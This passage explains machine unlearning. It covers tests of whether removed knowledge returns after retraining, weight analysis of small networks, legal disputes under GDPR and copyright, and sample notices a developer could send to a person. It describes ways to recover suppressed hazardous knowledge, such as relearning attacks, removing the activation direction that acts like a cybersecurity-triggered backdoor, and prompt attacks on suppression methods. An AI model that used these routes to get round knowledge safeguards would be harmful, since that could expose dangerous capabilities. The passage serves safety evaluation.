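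More recent results also favour preparing for removal during training. AE Studio, the company that developed removable modules with Anthropic, reports that the knowledge it removed did not return when it simulated attackers retraining the model. When it ran the same attack on a model treated with a leading method for existing models, the knowledge returned almost to its original level. But resistance to retraining varies even among models that never had the knowledge. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported that filtering the training data of protein models was effective but might not withstand retraining. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so quick relearning alone does not prove that knowledge was only hidden.

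### Reading the weights of a small network

The most direct test would be to look at the weights and see whether the knowledge is there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did this in networks with only two layers. Each network received a list of true and false values and had to decide whether they satisfied a formula such as

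$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h) \vee \ldots$$

This formula is true if all four values in at least one group are true. Each group, or clause, stands for a concept. After training, some neurons have large weights for the values in a particular clause, and others cancel false positives. A researcher can therefore see how the network recognises each clause.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 for each of the four values in a clause and activates when the total exceeds 7. It activates only if all four values are true, which gives a total of 8. If a removal method lowers each weight to 1.7, the total is at most 6.8 and the neuron never activates. The network no longer recognises the clause, but the weights still form the same pattern, and raising each of them by 0.06 would make the neuron activate for the clause again.

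Kodama and colleagues found something close to this after two of the three removal methods they tried. They compared the weight patterns before and after removal using cosine distance, which is 0 for patterns that point in the same direction and 1 for patterns at right angles. They then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through the data and recorded when it again recognised the removed clause in 80% of cases.

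| Method | Median passes needed, training on the removed clause | Median passes needed, training only on other clauses | Cosine distance, neurons that detect clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (46% of runs recovered) | 0.000 |
| Subtracting the change that training on the clause produces | 10 | 14 (83% of runs recovered) | 0.004 |
| Distillation on the other clauses only | 17 | No run recovered | 1.013 |

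The distilled network had learned a new arrangement without the old pattern for the clause, but it still learned the clause in 17 passes when trained on it directly. The networks from the other two methods took 7 and 10 passes, which is faster than learning the clause afresh, but not by a large factor. Training on other clauses distinguishes the methods much more clearly, because it gives the network no information about the removed clause.

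To see how the clause came back, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the change during recovery lay along the line that the removal had followed. After the subtraction method, the share was between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas a change in a random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause of four values. They conclude that retraining reverses the removal of the clause from the weights rather than just disturbing them. This seems likely, but the measure may make the evidence look stronger than it is. The four values in a clause have the same role, so almost any training will raise or lower their weights together, and two such changes lie along nearly the same line whatever caused them.

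### Finding the switch in a language model

Researchers can now find parts of the mechanism that hides an answer in a language model, though nobody can read the model's weights completely. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of the treated models with those of the originals and found two main kinds of change.

Models trained with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or two related methods seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it in the last ones. According to 新智元, these methods had strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

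Other methods worked more like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Text about cybersecurity triggered the model to disrupt its own computation. Methods of this kind had some of the best results on the usual letter test. For two of them, the researchers found the single direction in which the method had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions, and removed that shift. The correct answer was then the most probable one on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

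This is stronger evidence of suppression than the restored birds. One direction shared by all the questions can't contain a separate answer to each, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model. The researchers also returned a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before the removal, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. That test is slightly less conclusive, because the restored neurons may themselves have contained some of the knowledge.

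Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than delete it. This finding gives only limited support to the infeasibility argument, because it concerns methods applied after ordinary training. Such methods usually train a model to give worse answers, which is easy to achieve by disrupting or blocking an answer. Some other change to the weights might still delete the knowledge.

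### Allowing for false alarms

A model may answer correctly even when the removal worked, because it can infer the answer from facts that were meant to stay, guess it from the question or draw on general knowledge. The best sign of this is that the reference model gives the same answer.

Suppose the safety staff remove biology from a small model that they can afford to retrain from scratch. They test three versions of it on 400 multiple-choice questions about pathogens:

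| Test | Original model | Treated model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 70% | 26% | 35% |
| Best of ten kinds of prompt | 73% | 52% | 40% |
| After retraining on other biology texts | 74% | 68% | 50% |

The reference model gets 35% on direct questions, above the 25% expected from guessing, because it has learned some medicine. To find how much of the original advantage is still there, the staff can calculate

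$$\frac{\text{treated} - \text{reference}}{\text{original} - \text{reference}}$$

For the best prompts, this is $(52 - 40)/(73 - 40)$, or 36%. After retraining, it is $(68 - 50)/(74 - 50)$, or 75%. Without the reference model, the staff might have compared 68% with the original 70% and reported that nearly all the knowledge had come back. The corrected figure is lower, but it still means the removal mostly hid the knowledge. With 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.5 percentage points, so gaps of 12 and 18 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

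The calculation gives −26% for direct questions because the treated model does worse than one that was never trained on biology. It avoids correct answers that the other model would sometimes give. A tester who looked only at this row might think the removal was especially thorough.

For their large model, the staff need a substitute for the reference, such as the small models or an earlier saved version, and the percentage will depend on which one they choose.

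The same comparison can show whether a treated model that still calls Ada the mayor has only inferred it from council minutes. A relearning test for her phone number can't retrain the model on the number itself, because any model would learn it. The developer could instead retrain a copy on other removed numbers from the same forum and rank Ada's number among the 1,000 possible endings. A model never trained on her number would rank it in the top ten only about 1% of the time. If the developer has removed only one number, there is nothing suitable to retrain on, so the developer has to rank it without retraining. A membership inference test could provide weak evidence that the post was in the training data, but it is too error-prone to settle the matter.

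### When hiding the knowledge is enough

Most people use language models on a developer's servers. They can't read the activations, put features back or retrain a copy. The developer can limit the number of attempts to recover hidden knowledge and watch for suspicious ones. If the safety staff's policy requires only that the public can't get help with pathogens, hidden knowledge may be acceptable as long as people can't recover it through prompts alone.

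Suppression also leaves the knowledge available for legitimate work. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that the same virology could help a malicious person design a pathogen or a researcher create a vaccine, and it lists access for trusted users as one goal of such a system. A developer who deleted the virology instead of suppressing it would need a second model for trusted users.

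The argument holds only if prompts cannot recover the hidden information, and they did recover it when Gupta and colleagues attacked four suppression methods. A developer who relies on suppression should test it with many kinds of prompt and add other safeguards, such as a separate filter on the answers. Customers must not be able to retrain the model through a paid service, since that would let them run a relearning attack without seeing the weights. AISI warns that if the weights become public, people can often remove separate safety filters and cheaply undo protections added after training.

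A developer could also restore hidden knowledge by accident while teaching the model something unrelated. In the small networks, retraining on other clauses brought back what gradient ascent had hidden, and O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking in a language model. The tests therefore have to be repeated after every update.

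## What can be claimed under data protection and copyright law

Tests can show that a model gives Ada's phone number a probability of 0.90, but they can't settle whether the model "stores" the number in a legal sense. Regulators and courts have disagreed on this. If the model does store the number, Ada may be entitled to a change in the model itself. Otherwise, she can ask only for changes to the training data and to the chatbot's answers.

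Her claim would rest on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation has processed the data unlawfully (Velli, 2024). Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some kinds of research, so Ada has a better case for erasing her phone number than her public office. The GDPR does not apply to facts about biology, which aren't information about a person.

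Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it remains disputed whether the right to erasure covers trained models as well as training data. Unlearning researchers often assume that it does.

### The argument that models store only fragments

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a 2024 discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, makes the case against Ada by arguing that language models store no personal data.

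The argument starts from how a model splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments identifies anyone. The model keeps only relationships between them. For example, "ller" is more probable after "Mü" than "he", which would make the German word "Mühe" (effort). The commissioner regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about Mia Müller. By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property.

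The commissioner knows that researchers have extracted training data from models, but doubts that this changes the legal position. Under EU case law, data is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, and the attacker needs the original training data to tell a memorised answer from an invented one. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany.

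If the thesis is right, Ada can demand that the developer erase her number from the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the weights. The developer must respect her rights during training, but violating them then would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The description of tokens is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A digital phone book also consists of digits that identify nobody by themselves, and their arrangement makes it personal data. In the invented model, the weights make Ada's digits 900 times more probable after the text of the forum post than they would be without it, and no general pattern in the language explains this increase. Mia Müller is a convenient example because both names are common in German, so a model would link the fragments without having read about any particular person.

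The argument about effort is better, but whether it holds depends on the record. Llama 3.1 70B recited a Harry Potter book when given only the first few words, and Ada doesn't need the training data to recognise her own number. The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, correctly noting that no key could restore the full training set from a model, but Ada is asking only about her ten-digit number.

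### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, took a different view in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to supply it. It does not conclude that every model contains personal data. National authorities have to decide case by case, and they should regard a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

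1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

Under this approach, extraction tests become legal evidence. But removing Ada's number would not make the model anonymous, because the test for anonymity also covers everyone else whose data the developer used. Filtering the chatbot's answers would not be enough either, because the Board wants authorities to consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure. The difference between deleting a number and hiding it, which relearning and similar tests are meant to detect, can therefore matter legally even if no user would notice it.

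If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is anonymous and that operating it involves no personal data, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation. If the model retains personal data, an authority has to judge how far the unlawful training affects later use. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the training data.

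Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue against the Hamburg thesis in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that a JPEG file is personal data if it allows someone to identify the person in the picture, even though nobody can see a face in its bytes, and that the same should apply to weights. The Danish data protection authority had compared models to statistical reports, which contain only aggregated results. They reply that, unlike with a model, nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get personal data back. They add that data can be personal without being accurate, just as a blurred photograph can still identify someone.

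Nolte and colleagues also edited GPT-J 6B, an open model, so that it gave "Macron" instead of "Trump" as the last name of the president of the USA. When they asked in a different way, the model still answered "Trump". They take the edit as evidence that the model stores personal data. This seems weaker than their other arguments, because a successful edit shows only that the changed weights affect the answer. The failure on the second question is more useful for judging an erasure, since a developer who had tested only the first question would have reported success.

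Nolte and colleagues also go further than the Board, reading its opinion as implying that most models are personal data. If they are right, a developer would need a legal basis every time it shared a model, and people could demand to know what the model holds about them. Fines for serious breaches can reach 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nolte and colleagues accept that some of these duties are very hard to fulfil, but rightly say that this doesn't stop the law from applying.

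Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) started from the Board's position in a public consultation that ran until 31 August 2025. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) defines memorisation broadly, including paraphrases if they help to identify someone. By this definition, the model has memorised that Ada is mayor, although each of the forty news pages has a memorisation score of only about 0.01. Lawyers and researchers may therefore mean different things by "memorised".

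The BfDI asked developers what they do when someone wants personal data erased from a model, and promised to report on their answers. It also asked whether each prompt involves processing all the personal data in the weights, even if the model's output contains none. If so, the developer would be processing Ada's phone number even when a user asked about tennis.

### Copies of lyrics, photographs and songs

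In copyright law, the corresponding question is whether a model contains a copy of a work. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts. A newspaper could object if a model reproduced its article about Ada, but not if the model stored only the fact that she was mayor. Copyright claims therefore mostly concern records, while a data protection claim can also concern a fact that many pages repeat.

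Munich Regional Court I ruled on 11 November 2025 in a case about song lyrics brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, GEMA argued that the model worked like a database and always gave the same output for a given prompt. OpenAI replied that the model stored no particular training data and that its parameters reflected what it had learned from the whole training set. These are exaggerated versions of the data-level and feature-level views. Unlike a database, a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but it can also store particular texts almost word for word.

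The court ruled for GEMA on the main points. It regarded both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in the chatbot's answers as reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court held that the EU's exception for text and data mining covers assembling the training data but not training the model.

The Munich court's definition of memorisation requires that the parameters "completely adopt the training data", as translated in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court established this by comparing the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and ruling out chance because the texts were long and complex. This reasoning is sound, but some of the evidence does not support "completely". When asked for the lyrics of "Atemlos", the chatbot gave a few correct lines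 and then invented the rest.

According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The commentary *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court treated statistical patterns as fixed copies merely because someone could reconstruct the lyrics from them.

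Earlier the same month, the High Court of England and Wales had reached the opposite result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Judge Joanna Smith held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, she reasoned that the weights were the product of statistical patterns, and that copying photographs during training did not turn the finished model into a copy of them. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

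The two rulings may conflict less than they seem to. Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* attributes the English result to the finding that the model did not store Getty's images, whereas the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. A model can learn from millions of works and memorise only some of them, so both findings could be correct. The judges would clearly disagree only if they reached different conclusions from the same evidence of memorisation.

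In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. GEMA had prompted the model with the lyrics, title and a style description of each of six songs, but no information about the melody, and had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. It argued that neither chance nor the prompts could explain why the results resembled the originals. According to Conventus Law, Suno replied that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data, and that users were responsible for any resemblance.

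Suno's first argument may be true, but copyright concerns particular works, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues emphasise in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (2026). A model with room for 1% of its training songs could easily hold these six. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some of the original (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). It prohibited Suno from producing close imitations of the six songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*).

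A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for the whole Union, but its first case on generative AI may not. In that case, a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google over the chatbot Gemini. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the judges on 3 November to reject the questions about training as inadmissible. A press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles, and training is not an "online use" of them. Szpunar discussed the questions anyway and said that training involves reproduction, but called some of these views provisional.

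### The same measurement under different legal tests

Researchers can measure how likely a model is to reproduce a passage, but this doesn't settle how likely it has to be for the model to count as a copy. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that a model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means, and that such a model is itself a copy under copyright law. On this definition, the model is a copy even if no user ever asks for the text.

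More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright were pending in 2026. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to apply a more practical test and find a copy only if people can extract the work in a straightforward way. They consider this unsatisfying policy but the most likely outcome under current law.

Suppose a model reproduces a page of a novel in one of every 1,000 attempts. It contains a copy under the strict definition, but probably not under the practical one. The choice of definition also affects what removal achieves. If the developer makes extraction take a million attempts, the model may no longer contain a copy under the practical definition, but it still does under the strict one if some other method can recover the page.

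### Deleting data and controlling answers

Whichever test applies, a developer has to know whether the law requires removing data or changing what the chatbot tells people. Bogen and colleagues argue that discussions of unlearning often confuse the two, and describe five ways unlearning methods fail to match what people want from them.

If a law requires a developer to remove a training record, suppression would probably not comply, because it only makes the model less likely to give the answer. Removing the record also doesn't guarantee that the model will never produce what was in it. For example, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that has learned how phone numbers look may generate one that was deleted from its training data.

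A third problem is that a model's answers depend on the user's prompt as well as its weights. Even if the developer retrains the model without any page about Ada, a user can enter her age, address and occupation and ask about her health. The model may guess correctly from what it has learned about similar people, and deleting Ada's own data could not prevent that. A chatbot that can search the web may also find the forum post and repeat the number, even though the model no longer contains it.

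The developer also can't control what people do with the answers. This matters more for biology than for Ada, because a harmless explanation of how a virus spreads could help someone who intends harm. The fifth problem is that both removal and suppression can cause collateral damage.

A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. Similarly, the developer can block Ada's number only by keeping a record of it. Storing a scrambled version is safer, but there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so someone who obtained the scrambled version and knew the method could find Ada's by trying them all.

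The methods therefore suit different legal demands:

| What the law requires | Filter on the answers | Approximate removal | Retraining without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users must not receive the information | May be enough if it withstands varied prompts | May be enough if tests confirm it | May not be enough, because the model can infer or guess |
| Nobody can reasonably get it out of the model | Not enough if people may gain direct access | Depends on tests of the model itself | Usually enough for a record with no remaining copies |
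| The listed data must have no effect on the model | Not enough | Enough only with a suitable guarantee | Enough |

### What regulators can order

European authorities have a good deal of discretion in how they respond to unlawful training. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, they might impose fines, temporarily limit processing, order the erasure of part or all of the dataset, or order the model to be retrained. The EDPB requires these measures to be appropriate, necessary and proportionate in each case.

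Filters are the least expensive option. The Hamburg commissioner recommends them as protection against extraction, despite holding that the model stores no personal data. Nolte and colleagues reject that thesis, but they also think filtering may spare some developers from having to remove particular data from a model. Relying on filters is riskier in copyright cases after the Munich rulings, because if the memorised lyrics in the model are themselves an infringement, a filter on the answers leaves them there.

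Regulators have also required companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete models it had developed using its customers' photographs. That case concerned how the company had treated its users in general. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a developer to delete an entire model because of one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17, since the model also learned from the data of at least thousands of other people. Retraining after each request would be nearly as burdensome, though a developer could collect requests and retrain once for all of them.

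Ada's developer could reasonably delete the post immediately from the stored training data, apply a filter and an approximate removal to the current model, and leave the post out of the next training run. Whether an authority would accept the interim measures depends on how easily someone could still obtain the number, so the developer should keep the results of tests that measure this.

### What the developer can tell Ada

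The developer should not tell Ada that the model has "forgotten" her, because that claim is too vague to check. It also should not say that the model contains no personal data, because that would have to be true of everyone in the training data. To answer truthfully, the developer should explain which information it acted on, what it did, how it tested the result, and what the tests don't rule out.

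After removing the post's effect with an approximate method, the developer could write:

> We have deleted the forum post you reported from our stored training data and changed our current model to undo what it learned from that post. We did not retrain the model from scratch. In our tests, the changed model no longer ranked your phone number above other possible numbers, even after we briefly retrained a copy of it on similar material. These tests cannot prove that no trace remains. We searched for other copies of your number, but we may have missed some.

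After suppression, the answer has to make clear that the developer has not erased the number from the model:

> We have blocked our chatbot from giving out your phone number. The underlying model may still contain the number, and someone with direct access to the model might be able to recover it. We keep a protected record of your number, which we use only so that the filter can recognise it. We test the filter after each update. Please tell us if the chatbot reveals your number again.

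After retraining, the developer can make a stronger statement about the data, but still not an unlimited promise about the answers:

> We have trained a new model without the forum post or any other copy of your phone number that we could find. We have stopped using the old model and deleted our copies of it. An independent auditor can examine our training records. The new model may still produce the statement that you were mayor, because we did not remove the news reports about you. It could also produce your number by chance, or give a wrong number as yours. If our chatbot searches the web, it may find your number on a page that is still online, so we have blocked it from repeating the number.
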